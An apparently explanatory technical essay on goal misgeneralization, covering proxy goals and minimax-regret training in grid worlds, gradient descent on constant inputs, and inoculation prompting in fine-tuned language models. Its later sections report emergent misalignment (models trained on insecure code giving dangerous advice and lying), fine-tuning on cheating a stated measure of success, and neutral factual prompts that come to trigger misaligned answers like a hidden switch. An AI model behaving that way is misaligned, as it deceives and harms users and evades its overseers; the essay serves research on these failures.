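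Agents trained only on their current behaviour were prone to this problem. Agents that also learned from a large store of older experience did well from the new starting point. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones prevented the problem in another small maze but not in the corridor.

Suau tested a different remedy, which weights each update by the action's advantage. An action's advantage is its expected total reward minus the average for situations that the agent treats as the same. Suppose the agent distinguishes situations only by location and chooses the best action 90% of the time. At the last position, moving right with the key has an advantage of 0.006, while moving right without it has an advantage of −0.994. The rare, informative case therefore has a much larger effect on each update. Agents trained this way coped with unfamiliar routes in three small environments. But rescaling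 the advantages within each batch, as most implementations of a popular training algorithm do, removed the benefit.

### Why average reward permits the wrong goal

These experiments show that varied experience helps, but a designer also needs to know whether training will use it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this question for levels that separate a proxy goal from the true one. They call a level "C-distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true-goal reward more than C below the maximum possible.

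Suppose a share α of levels are C-distinguishing in training, and a larger share β are after training. The remaining levels are proxy non-distinguishing, like the parcel robot's training runs. As the previous section explained, a proxy-following policy can count as nearly optimal in training if α is no larger than the tolerance ε. The theorem also shows that such a policy can fall more than βC short of the best possible average after training. If α and ε are both 0.01, β is 1 and C is 0.5, a policy that falls at most 0.01 short of the best average in training can fall more than 0.5 short afterwards.

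Average reward can even favour the wrong goal. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes and elsewhere in 1%, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. A policy that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, while a policy that always heads for the cheese but makes occasional mistakes might average only 0.98.

| | Goes to the corner | Goes to the cheese, clumsily |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with cheese in the corner | 1 | 0.98 |
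| Reward with cheese elsewhere | 0 | 0.98 |
| Reward with cheese walled in | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward in training | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Lowest reward in any maze | 0 | 0 |
| Highest regret in any maze | 1 | 0.02 |

The last row uses regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the policy earns:

regret(π, level) = best possible reward(level) − reward(π, level).

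By average reward, the corner policy is slightly better. By worst-case regret, it is far worse.

### Minimizing the worst regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose choosing the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest, an objective called minimax regret. This is like training against an adversary that chooses the levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. If a mouse always went to the corner, the adversary would choose mazes with the cheese somewhere else.

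Their proof that this works is short. A policy that plays every level optimally has zero regret everywhere, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that, the policy has regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels the adversary could choose. The levels met after training are one such mixture, so

regret after training ≤ worst-case regret ≤ ε.

This bound does not depend on the share α. A distinguishing level counts in full even if the original generator rarely produces it, because the adversary can choose it with any frequency. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best possible average on every mixture of levels has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

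Maximizing the worst-case reward would not work as well. In the table, both policies earn nothing when the cheese is walled in, so their worst-case rewards are equal. An adversary that minimizes reward can pick unsolvable mazes, where the agent has nothing to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept were unsolvable for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% from the generator that put cheese in the corner. The agents performed poorly even in ordinary mazes. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero in a maze that no policy can solve.

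The guarantee requires that designers can generate levels that separate the proxy from the true goal, and that the reward is correct on those levels, but designers don't need to know what the proxy is. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. If it can't, even the best policy may have some unavoidable regret, which can weaken the bound.

### Results in three grid worlds

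No practical method finds the exact worst case, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two approximations with ordinary training on randomly generated levels. The first stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on those. The second, called ACCEL, also edits stored levels to produce similar ones. In the main experiments, the edits could change features such as the walls but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

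The experiments used three small environments. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests task. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and there were also tests with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels.

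Ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization until about 10% of levels were distinguishing in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal at 1%. ACCEL did best when the researchers computed the highest possible reward exactly, and it was then robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested.

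The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun would have been enough in the dish task but not in the other two, so there is no general safe percentage. The dish task shows one reason thresholds differ. The researchers gave the agent six copies of the dish's location but only one of the cheese's, which made the dish a more available cue. With one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares. Extra copies of the dish's location made ordinary training much more vulnerable but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

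Training for longer helped only slightly. In the dish task with one distinguishing level in 1,000, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also revisited the enlarged cheese region. They combined mazes that had the cheese in the corner with mazes that had it somewhere in a surrounding region, and varied the region's size. Agents given ordinary training scored poorly at every size. The regret-based methods trained agents on more of the informative mazes, and in some cases the agents learned the intended goal.

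### Failures that remained

The regret-based methods did not always work, partly because they require an estimate of the highest reward possible in a level. When the researchers did not calculate this exactly, they used the highest reward the agent had earned there. This worked badly in the keys task. The distinguishing levels had few chests, and the agent seldom did well in them by chance, so its best past score was too low. Its regret therefore looked small, and the adversary passed over these levels. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

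The researchers also tested agents on 122 possible cheese positions in a single maze from the corner task. More advanced methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels generally produced agents that succeeded at more positions, but some agents still failed at particular positions.

The most basic limit arises when a feature never varies. The adversary had no distinguishing levels to select when the original generator produced none and the edits could not create any. If every maze available to the adversary has its cheese in the corner, a mouse that goes straight to the corner has zero regret. ACCEL found informative mazes even though the generator always put the cheese in the corner, because the researchers had allowed the edits to move the cheese anywhere.

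## What gradient descent does with an input that never changes

The grey floors in training do not determine how the parcel robot will respond to a green one. But the robot's network still multiplies the floor-colour input by weights, and those weights will have some value when training ends.

The value that gradient descent reaches depends on which number represents the constant input, such as 0 or 3, and on whether the network adds that input to its output or multiplies another feature by it.

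### An input that is always zero

Suppose one of the robot's inputs, z, measures how green the floor is, so the grey floor gives z = 0. Let the robot's score for a door be

f = w·x + v·z,

where x is a cue that varies, such as the colour of the door. If e is the slope of the loss with respect to f, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

Δw = −η·e·x

Δv = −η·e·z = 0.

The weight v therefore keeps its starting value, which is usually a small random number. In a building with z = 1, that random number is added to every score.

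He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, show this for linear regression and extend it to networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In these networks, training never changes the first-layer weights on an input that is always zero. To illustrate this, they took a classifier of handwritten digits, found the direction in which the images varied least, and altered the first-layer weights along it. However large the alteration, the output for an image changed only when they also altered the image in that direction.

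A combination of input channels can be zero even when none of the channels is. For example, grey contains equal amounts of red, green and blue, so "green minus red" is zero on a grey floor. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that in linear regression every update is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent never moves the weights in a direction perpendicular to all of them.

The same thing can happen inside a network. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a ReLU neuron whose threshold lies above 1.98, the largest training input. The neuron never fires in training, so its weights receive no gradient, but a later input above the threshold would activate it.

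Networks made of several linear layers are an exception. He and colleagues show that the combined weight on an always-zero input can change in these networks, because it is a product of the layers' weights. It may shrink or grow, depending on the initial weights.

### How much the untrained weights matter

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated how sensitive a trained network remains to directions missing from its training data. Their network has d inputs and m neurons, with standard random starting weights, and they train only the first layer. The training data never vary from zero in ℓ of the d directions. For an input that activates k neurons, the slope of the output in the missing directions is, with high probability, at least

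√(kℓ / 2md).

If half the neurons are active and half the directions are missing, this is about 0.35, regardless of the network's size. An input whose d coordinates are each about 1 has length √d, so in a large network, a change that is tiny relative to the input can change the output a lot.

Melamed and colleagues also proved that, when the missing directions sufficiently outnumber the neurons, a small change confined to those directions can flip the network's decision. The same direction works for every input, and only the size of the change has to differ. The change makes neurons that push the output one way more active, but not neurons that push it the other way.

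An accidental change to the constant inputs moves the output much less than a change chosen using the network's weights. For example, a network of this kind might have 784 inputs, 400 of them always zero in training, and half its neurons active. If one of those 400 inputs rises to 1 and the same neurons stay active, the output typically moves by about 0.025. If all 400 rise to 1, the output moves by about 0.5, because their random contributions mostly cancel. A change of the same total length, aligned with the weights, would move it by about 10.

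A green floor is this kind of accident. It would add noise to the robot's scores, and the noise would differ if the company retrained the robot from another random seed. The noise could make the robot get a close decision wrong, but it is unlikely to give the robot a consistent new goal.

### Shrinking the weights

One remedy is to start with smaller weights. The sensitivity in the missing directions is proportional to the size of the starting weights, so dividing them by ten divides it by ten. Another is weight decay, which multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where λ sets the strength of the decay. Useful weights recover through their gradients, but a weight without a gradient only shrinks:

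v after T steps = (1 − ηλ)^T · v at the start.

With ηλ = 0.0001, about 37% of the weight remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 50,000.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network trained on images of handwritten digits reduced to 32 directions. The network became more robust to changes outside those directions, but its robustness within them barely changed. Weight decay is less selective because it also shrinks weights that the task needs. In an experiment by He and colleagues, stronger decay made the network more stable in the directions missing from the data but increased its training and test losses.

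He and colleagues also consider adding random noise to the missing directions during training. The constant input then varies without affecting the label, so the data contain evidence that it doesn't matter. For linear models, halving the size of the noise roughly quadruples the number of examples needed to control the weight equally well. ReLU networks needed even more data.

Large language models have many inputs that are always zero in training. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores a separate row of input weights for each. A token that never appears in training is therefore an input that stays at zero. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes how such tokens can lead a model to produce false or garbled text when they appear in a prompt.

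Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, found the effect of weight decay in published models. In OLMoE-1B-7B, whose training corpus is public, 251 token embeddings had shrunk almost to zero. None of the corresponding tokens occurred in a 364-million-token sample of the corpus. All but one of these embeddings had lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths, about what weight decay alone would produce over the model's training schedule.

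The audit covered 291 repositories, and 67 contained usable tokens with rows this close to zero. All 67 were among the 190 models that keep separate input and output weights. The other 101 use the same weights for input and output, and the output side receives a gradient at every step, even for a token that never occurs.

Near-zero weights can disrupt later training that uses the token. In models that process text partly through gated recurrences instead of attention, one such token can produce a gradient so large that a standard safeguard overflows and cancels the whole update. This happened on about 20% of steps when Liu and colleagues continued training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text. Ordinary transformers did not have this problem when the token came after other text.

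### A second intercept

Now suppose the floor input is fixed at some c other than zero. Let the score for a door be

f = w·x + b + v·c,

where b is the intercept, a learned number that the network adds whatever its inputs are. The training data determine the total offset B = b + cv, but not how b and v divide it. Gradient descent does divide it in a definite way, because each step changes the two weights by

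Δb = −η·e

Δv = −η·e·c.

The second change is always c times the first. If both weights start at zero, v = cb throughout training, so B = b + c²b = (1 + c²)b. The constant contributes cv = c²b, and its share of the offset is

c²b / (1 + c²)b = c² / (1 + c²).

For c = 1 this is one half, and for c = 3 it is nine tenths. The coding of the floor therefore affects what the network stores in the constant, but not the training scores.

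Suppose the robot has learned a weight of w = 4 for redness and an offset of −2, so red doors score 2 and white doors score −2. It enters a door if the score is positive. The table shows what happens in a building where the floor input drops to zero.

| Floor input in training | Constant's share of the offset | Offset at c = 0 | Red door at c = 0 | White door at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
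| 3 | 9/10 | −0.2 | 3.8 | −0.2 |

The robot still makes the right decisions, but if it trained with c = 3, it now rejects white doors only narrowly. If the input went from 3 to −3 instead, the offset would become 1.6 and the robot would enter every door. Red doors would still score exactly 4 points more than white ones, so a robot that always chose the highest-scoring door would behave as before.

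The split also has the smallest b² + v² of all those that give the right offset. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) describes the more general result that gradient descent on a least-squares problem with many exact solutions converges to the one with the smallest norm when it starts from zero. If it starts elsewhere, v − cb keeps its initial value, because each step changes v by c times as much as it changes b. When c = 0, the input is always zero and v itself stays at its initial value.

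Weight decay on both b and v gradually removes this leftover difference and brings the constant's share back to c²/(1 + c²). But many training recipes decay only weight matrices, which would shrink v but not b. The offset then moves slowly into the intercept, where a change of floor can't affect it.

Other training algorithms divide the offset differently. Sign descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount at each step. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) includes a proof that sign descent on a linear problem, starting from zero, gives all the weights equal magnitude. With one intercept and one constant input of value c > 0, the constant input's share of the offset would then be c/(1 + c), or three quarters for c = 3.

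Adam, a widely used algorithm that rescales each weight's updates, can behave similarly. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) describes results for linear classifiers in which Adam tends toward solutions whose largest weight is small, while gradient descent tends toward solutions with a short weight vector. *Watch Your Step* (2026) finds that the kind of solution Adam tends toward depends on how the learning rate changes during training. The nine-tenths figure, which is exact for plain gradient descent, is therefore only a rough guide for Adam.

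### A constant that multiplies a goal feature

A shifted offset adds the same amount to every door. A constant can have a more selective effect if the network multiplies another feature by it. Let g be a feature that marks the goal, such as visible pigeonholes, and let the score be

f = (u + cv)·g.

If c = 1 in every training run, the score depends only on the sum u + v. The weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (−2, 3) all give f = g on the grey floor. At c = 0, they give f = g, 0.5g and −2g. The third pair would make the robot avoid the pigeonholes it had sought in training.

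Plain gradient descent again selects one of these solutions. The updates are

Δu = −η·e·g

Δv = −η·e·g·c.

When c = 1, the two weights receive equal updates, so if they start at zero they stay equal and each provides half the response. If c then drops to zero, half the response to the goal feature disappears. For a general c, the fraction that remains is 1/(1 + c²), which is a tenth when c = 3.

A weaker response to one feature can change which goal the robot pursues, because another feature may now outweigh it. Take the intended cue G and the proxy P from the two-cue classifier earlier, but let P be only 1.2 times as large as G. Suppose that the floor input multiplies G but not P:

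f = (u + cv)·G + w·P.

Training from zero with c = 1 gives u = v = a and w = 1.2a, where a grows as training continues. In a building where the pigeonholes are behind a blue door and the red door leads elsewhere, the two cues favor different doors.

| | Floor input still 1 | Floor input drops to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the pigeonholes | 2a | a |
| Pull towards the red door | 1.44a | 1.44a |
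| Where the robot goes | mailroom | boiler room |

The robot can still recognize a red door and deliver a parcel there, but it follows a different cue on the new floor. A feature that carried no information about reward determines which of two goals the robot pursues.

This result requires the floor to affect the two cues unevenly. If it multiplied both cues in the same way, both pulls would fall by half at c = 0 and the stronger one would still be stronger, so changing the floor would not switch the robot's goal. The robot also needs a proxy, or some other competing feature, to follow instead. The algebra shows that a constant can switch goals, but not how often trained agents contain gates of this kind.

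An ordinary ReLU neuron can act as a gate without explicit multiplication. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(g + c − 1), with g between 0 and 1. When c = 1, it outputs g. When c = 0, its input is never positive, so it outputs zero. Removing the constant therefore turns off the neuron's response to the goal, even though the constant only adds to the neuron's input.

### The start marker in language models

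Some language models come to depend on a constant input. Developers often put a special marker at the beginning of every text, and models tend to give it a lot of attention even though it carries no information about the text that follows. Attention is the operation a transformer uses to combine information from earlier tokens, with weights that sum to one. Each layer has several units, called heads, that do this separately.

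In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 120 million parameters, some of them always with the marker first. When they removed the marker at test time from a model trained this way, its validation loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual, that is like going from choosing among about 15 equally likely next tokens to choosing among about 1,900. A model trained without the fixed marker had a loss of 2.69 with a marker in front of the text and 2.70 without one.

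The marker works partly like an intercept. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first token as a bias that absorbs surplus attention while adding little to the result. But since the attention weights sum to one, attention to the marker also reduces the weight on every other token. If a head gives the marker 80% of its attention, removing the marker makes the weight on every other token five times larger, provided nothing else changes.

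Barbero and colleagues examined one head in the model Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head attends to the start marker, which leaves it with almost no effect.

A model doesn't need this particular constant. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found little difference in downstream performance between models pretrained with and without a start marker. But if the marker is always present during training, a model learns to use it and can fail badly without it. Barbero and colleagues found that the model became much worse at predicting text, which is a loss of skill. Their test did not involve a choice between goals.

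### Why networks also learn irrelevant features that vary

Training data contain evidence that a varying nuisance is irrelevant, but this doesn't necessarily make it safer than a constant one. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows how a network can fit that evidence and still mix the nuisance into the neurons that detect the cues the network uses.

Zhang and colleagues studied a classification task with two groups of features. Core features determine the label, which is +1 or −1, and are enough to classify every example. Background features are independent of the label, lie in directions perpendicular to the core features, and take values between 0 and 1 in training. Neither correlation with the label nor overlap with the core features can therefore explain why a network would use the background features. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with one layer of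 ReLU neurons by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay. They proved that it classifies new examples from the training distribution almost perfectly but also gives the background features substantial weight.

The cause is that neurons specialize. Early in training, a neuron fires about equally often for both classes. Its random starting weights favour one class slightly, and training amplifies the difference until the neuron fires for nearly all examples of that class and almost none of the other. Only examples that make the neuron fire can change its weights. Those from its favoured class push its weight on a background feature z up in proportion to z, and those from the other class push it down. If we treat z as roughly independent of whether the neuron fires, the average update is proportional to

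E[z]·(p₊ − p₋),

where p₊ and p₋ are the neuron's firing rates for the favoured class and the other class. When the rates are equal, the pushes cancel. When they are 1 and 0, nothing cancels the upward push, and the weight grows although z says nothing about the label.

In a linear network, every neuron responds to every example, so the gradient contributions from the two classes cancel throughout training. Zhang and colleagues proved that linear networks in the same setting do not accumulate background features.

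The learned background weights do little harm while the background stays in its training range. In the test distribution, background features take values between −1 and 0, so they reduce the neurons' input. This weakens the response to the core features or switches it off, as in the ReLU gate above. The network's error becomes large even though the core features still identify every label.

The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues padded small photographs with red pixels that were uncorrelated with the labels and found clear colour differences in the features a deep network learned. They also trained networks to copy the internal representations of CLIP, an image model that performs well on unfamiliar pictures. The copies matched CLIP on familiar data but achieved only about half its robustness advantage on altered versions of a standard image collection. Feature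 contamination is a plausible explanation, but these experiments don't isolate it as the cause.

Lighting can therefore influence the robot's behavior even if it has zero covariance with reward. The robot trained in daylight and under lamps, but its pigeonhole detector might work less well in a much darker building. Training under a wider range of lighting would expose that weakness, while more runs under the same two conditions might not.

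The theorem does not cover strict constants, because it assumes that every background feature has a substantial variance. But the average update depends on the mean of z, not its variance, which suggests that the mechanism would also apply to constants. With z fixed at c, the update is proportional to c(p₊ − p₋), and a specialized neuron would gain weight on the constant. However, this formula describes a single step and doesn't prove that the trained network would rely on the constant. The theorem is also about classifiers that make errors, so it doesn't show that contamination leads an agent to pursue another goal.

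### Falling back on a constant guess

If unfamiliar features disturb a network's neurons, its output might be expected to become erratic. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more orderly pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a single constant value. This was close to the best guess that a model could make without seeing the input at all:

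best constant guess = the value f that minimizes the average training loss.

For an ordinary classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. Kang and colleagues observed the pattern across eight image and text datasets, with three kinds of loss function. The exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" reports that a network's predictions often move toward a constant as inputs become less like the training data, and traces this to the way signals pass through the layers. A trained layer responds strongly to the few directions that were common in training. Unfamiliar inputs align less well with these directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. The learned bias terms do not shrink, so they come to dominate the output. With the signal removed entirely,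 the bias terms alone produced an output close to the single constant prediction that minimizes average training loss.

The fallback can be useful if designers choose the training objective with it in mind. In one experiment, a model could name one of ten classes, for a reward of 1 if right and −4 if wrong, or abstain for a reward of 0. Naming a fixed class is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. The predictions of a model trained to estimate the reward of each option therefore moved towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and the model abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier kept naming classes because it had never learned that abstaining could be the best option.

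This finding limits what we can predict from the gating example. A green floor might weaken the robot's response to every cue, not just the pigeonholes, and leave it with a default action instead of a new destination. But the default may also be unreliable when a constant changes. If nine tenths of an offset came from the floor input, a new floor would change the default too.

Reversion also depends on how the input changes. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reviews proofs that ReLU networks approach straight-line functions far from the origin and can become arbitrarily confident there. Those proofs concern inputs that grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly tested changes such as noise, rotation and a different picture style. An input that jumped from 1 to 1,000 could therefore produce an extreme score where a moderate change would produce a cautious one.

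Kang and colleagues left open how standard reinforcement learning methods behave on unfamiliar inputs. For a policy, the best constant guess would be the action that works best on average, which need not be cautious. In CoinRun that action would probably be moving right, so an agent that had stopped responding to what it saw could still appear to be heading for the end of the level.

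## Constant prompts that switch learned behaviour on and off

The gating calculation suggests that a constant input can switch a learned behaviour on and off, and language models allow a direct test of this. Researchers can put the same sentence in front of every training example, making it a constant feature like the grey floor, then remove it after training and see which learned behaviours disappear.

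### Asking for the unwanted trait

Most of the evidence comes from inoculation prompting, a technique that two research groups introduced independently in October 2025. It is meant for training data that teach a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. Developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to every example, fine-tune an already working model (train it further) on the result, and leave the instruction out when they use the model. The fine-tuning in these studies is almost always supervised, so the model learns to reproduce given answers and receives no reward.

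Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. The fine-tuned model used both Spanish and capitals, even for unrelated questions. The researchers then repeated the training on answers that all had both traits, but added the system prompt (instructions given to the model before the user's message) "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without that prompt, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. A model trained with the prompt "You always capitalize your responses." and tested without it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

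In a related experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish ones came with the instruction to speak Spanish. The model then reliably answered in French. The instruction was not constant here, so the data showed which language went with it. The data in the experiment with capitals contained no such contrast, yet the instruction still separated the two traits.

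Tan and colleagues also tried the technique on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which a model trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues used three datasets that have this effect: insecure code, cheating on the stated measure of success, and odd aesthetic preferences, such as for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases. The models still showed the narrow behaviour without the prompt, so they had not simply failed to learn from the data.

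For insecure code, a prompt describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors worked, but a placebo with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors did not. A meaningless trigger string didn't work either. Even "You are evil." was much less effective than prompts containing the word "malicious".

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to a proxy. They trained a model to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Training reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. The test reviews had the opposite relation, so a model that used ambiance as a shortcut did badly. When every training example included a statement that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment, the model relied on the shortcut much less afterwards. The best wording recovered most of the lost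 accuracy, while a statement about food or shoe size did much worse. Accuracy was lower when a statement about ambiance was included at test time, which indicates that the model was using the shortcut again.

In this experiment, a sentence that never varied in training helped determine which cue the model followed, much as the robot's choice between the pigeonholes and the red door depended on the grey floor. But the model had learned what the sentence meant before fine-tuning, while the floor had no prior meaning for the robot.

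### Less to learn, or a switch

One explanation is that the instruction already makes the unwanted trait likely, so training changes the model less. For example, a model that already gives a Spanish answer high probability has little to learn from one. The other explanation is that the model learns the trait but ties it to the instruction. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) calls this conditionalization, meaning that after training, the trait appears mainly when a pattern that was always present in training is present again.

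A small calculation shows how the two effects can combine. Let c be 1 when the added sentence is present and 0 when it isn't, and let the model's score for answering in Spanish be

s = u + v·c,

with the probability of Spanish p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The training loss on a Spanish answer is −ln p, and its push on the score is 1 − p. If the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, the push is 0.99. If an instruction has already raised this to 90%, the push is only 0.1.

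As in the gating calculation, u and v change by equal amounts because c = 1 in every example. Suppose training stops when the probability reaches 99% with the sentence present. The score has to rise by 9.2 if the probability starts at 1%, but only by 2.4 if it starts at 90%. Half of the rise goes into u, and only that half remains when the sentence is removed.

| Added to the training examples | Rise in score needed | Rise in u | Spanish without the sentence |
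|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.2 | 9.2 | 99% |
| One unrelated sentence | 9.2 | 4.6 | 50% |
| One request for Spanish | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3% |
| Thousands of different requests for Spanish | 2.4 | about 2.4 | 10% |

The last row assumes that each wording has its own weight v. No single wording then appears often enough for its v to change much, so nearly all of the change goes into u. In a real model, different wordings share most of their internal features, so rephrasing should have a weaker effect.

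In this simple model, an unrelated sentence weakens the trait only by acting as a switch. A relevant request weakens it further because it also leaves less to learn. Experiments with unrelated sentences and rephrased requests can therefore help separate the two effects.

There is good evidence that a constant prompt's effect depends on what the model already expects from it. Tan and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer in German under the system prompt "You are Alice." and in Spanish under "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned it on German answers under the Alice prompt only. The model still answered in Spanish under the Bob prompt. When they skipped the first stage, the same fine-tuning made it answer in German under the Bob prompt too. The Alice prompt was constant in both cases, but it kept German from spreading only when the model already associated Alice with German.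 A similar test with capital letters gave a weaker effect.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the training signal inside the same model as it learned an "evil" persona. Prompts requesting evil behaviour lowered the model's loss on the training answers and moved the part of the gradient that strengthened the persona close to zero, while neutral prompts left that part in place. When the researchers forced its sign during training, the persona grew stronger or weaker as predicted. But removing that part altogether left the protection from inoculation prompts intact, so the change in the gradient cannot fully explain that protection.

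### Unrelated sentences and thousands of rephrasings

If a constant prompt can switch a trait on and off regardless of its meaning, an unrelated sentence should also suppress the trait. Riché and Warncke tested this in seven setups adapted from the two original papers. Their unrelated prompts included "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." and a description of a perfume designer in New York. They also replaced single inoculation prompts with thousands of rephrasings. The table shows how strong they judged each effect to be.

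| Training data | Unrelated sentence suppressed some trait | Rephrasing brought back suppressed traits |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | strong | strong |
| Spanish and capitals | no | strong |
| Bad medical advice | moderate | strong |
| Insecure code | moderate | strong |
| Cheating on a stated measure | moderate | strong |
| Code that passes only the visible test | inconclusive | inconclusive |
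| Persuasive but toxic replies | moderate | inconclusive |

Unrelated prompts made the Spanish and capitals traits carry over better to new questions, which the simple calculation does not predict. For insecure code, one unrelated sentence clearly reduced emergent misalignment, but the general prompt about a malicious assistant did not.

With French as the wanted trait and capitals as the unwanted one, a single inoculation prompt nearly eliminated both. Using thousands of rephrasings instead restored the French, as expected, without bringing back the capitals. In most of the other setups, rephrasing brought back the unwanted trait too. This is hard to interpret because varying the wording may weaken the switch and also make each request less effective at eliciting the trait.

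Riché and Warncke trained on insecure code under the model's default system prompt and tested under "You are a helpful assistant." They found significantly less emergent misalignment than when they used the same prompt for training and testing, even though neither prompt was related to code or misbehaviour. A researcher who changes a standard prompt between training and testing could therefore conclude that misalignment has been reduced when the new prompt is only suppressing it.

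These experiments used small models and one training run per data point. Some of the inoculation prompts also asked for exactly what the training answers contained, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn and can prevent training from having any effect. Riché and Warncke conclude that switches explain part of the published effect, and that how much they explain depends on the setup. They also suspect that successful inoculation relies on a selective switch that forms quickly for the unwanted trait, so the model doesn't need to learn the trait in general.

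Other results give less support to the idea that any constant prompt works. Wichers and colleagues tried four unrelated instructions in their test-cheating setup, such as "Do not write any code in C#", and these were much less effective than requests to cheat at preventing cheating after training. Across four comparisons, they found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt elicited the unwanted behaviour before training and how well it prevented that behaviour afterwards. Grant and colleagues found that unrelated prompts gave almost no protection. Models trained on evil answers after random sentences still acquired 97% as much evil expression as they would have otherwise, and models trained with neutral instructions acquired 95% as much.

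The placement of the sentence may explain some of the disagreement. Grant and colleagues put their added sentences in the user's message and used the same system prompt in training and in their main tests, so the model still had a constant it could tie the persona to. When they changed the system prompt at test time, most of the evil expression that had survived inoculation disappeared, and several unrelated prompts then appeared to protect the model as well. The number of prompts also mattered. Single inoculation prompts prevented the persona almost completely, while drawing at random from three left an average score of 31.6 out of 100, compared with 91.7 without protection.

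### Facts about Iceland

An August 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B gives the clearest case of a meaningless constant turning learned behaviour on and off. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the model on the same bad medical advice, changing only the training system prompt. One copy had the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, and another had three neutral facts, including "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." The researcher then asked eight questions unrelated to medicine, with and without the training prompt, and had another language model judge the answers.

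| Training prompt | Misaligned, no prompt | Misaligned, training prompt restored | Original model, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 0.0% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Neutral facts | 0.4% | 22.6% | 0.2% |

The last column is the essential control. The model trained under the malicious prompt misbehaved when the prompt returned, but so did the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice. The trained model's 36.8% may therefore reflect only obedience to the prompt. The neutral facts contain no instruction to misbehave and had almost no effect on the original model, so fine-tuning made them trigger misbehaviour.

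The switch did not depend on what the sentences meant. With the prompt "Iceland has many mosquitoes everywhere.", 22.9% of answers were misaligned. Factual sentences that had not appeared in training produced similar rates. The rate was 23.8% for "The Sahara desert was once entirely green." and between 17.3% and 23.3% for sentences about Venus, freezing water and piano keys. A much longer statement about continental drift produced 24.5%. The original model gave no misaligned answers to any of these prompts, in about 700 to 770 responses per prompt.

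The instruction "Respond using complete sentences only." left the rate at 0.3%. The model may have tied its misbehaviour to factual statements as a type of prompt, though this rests on a single instruction. If so, this is another case in which what counts as constant depends on how the prompts are described. The three training sentences differed in wording and subject, but all were short statements of fact.

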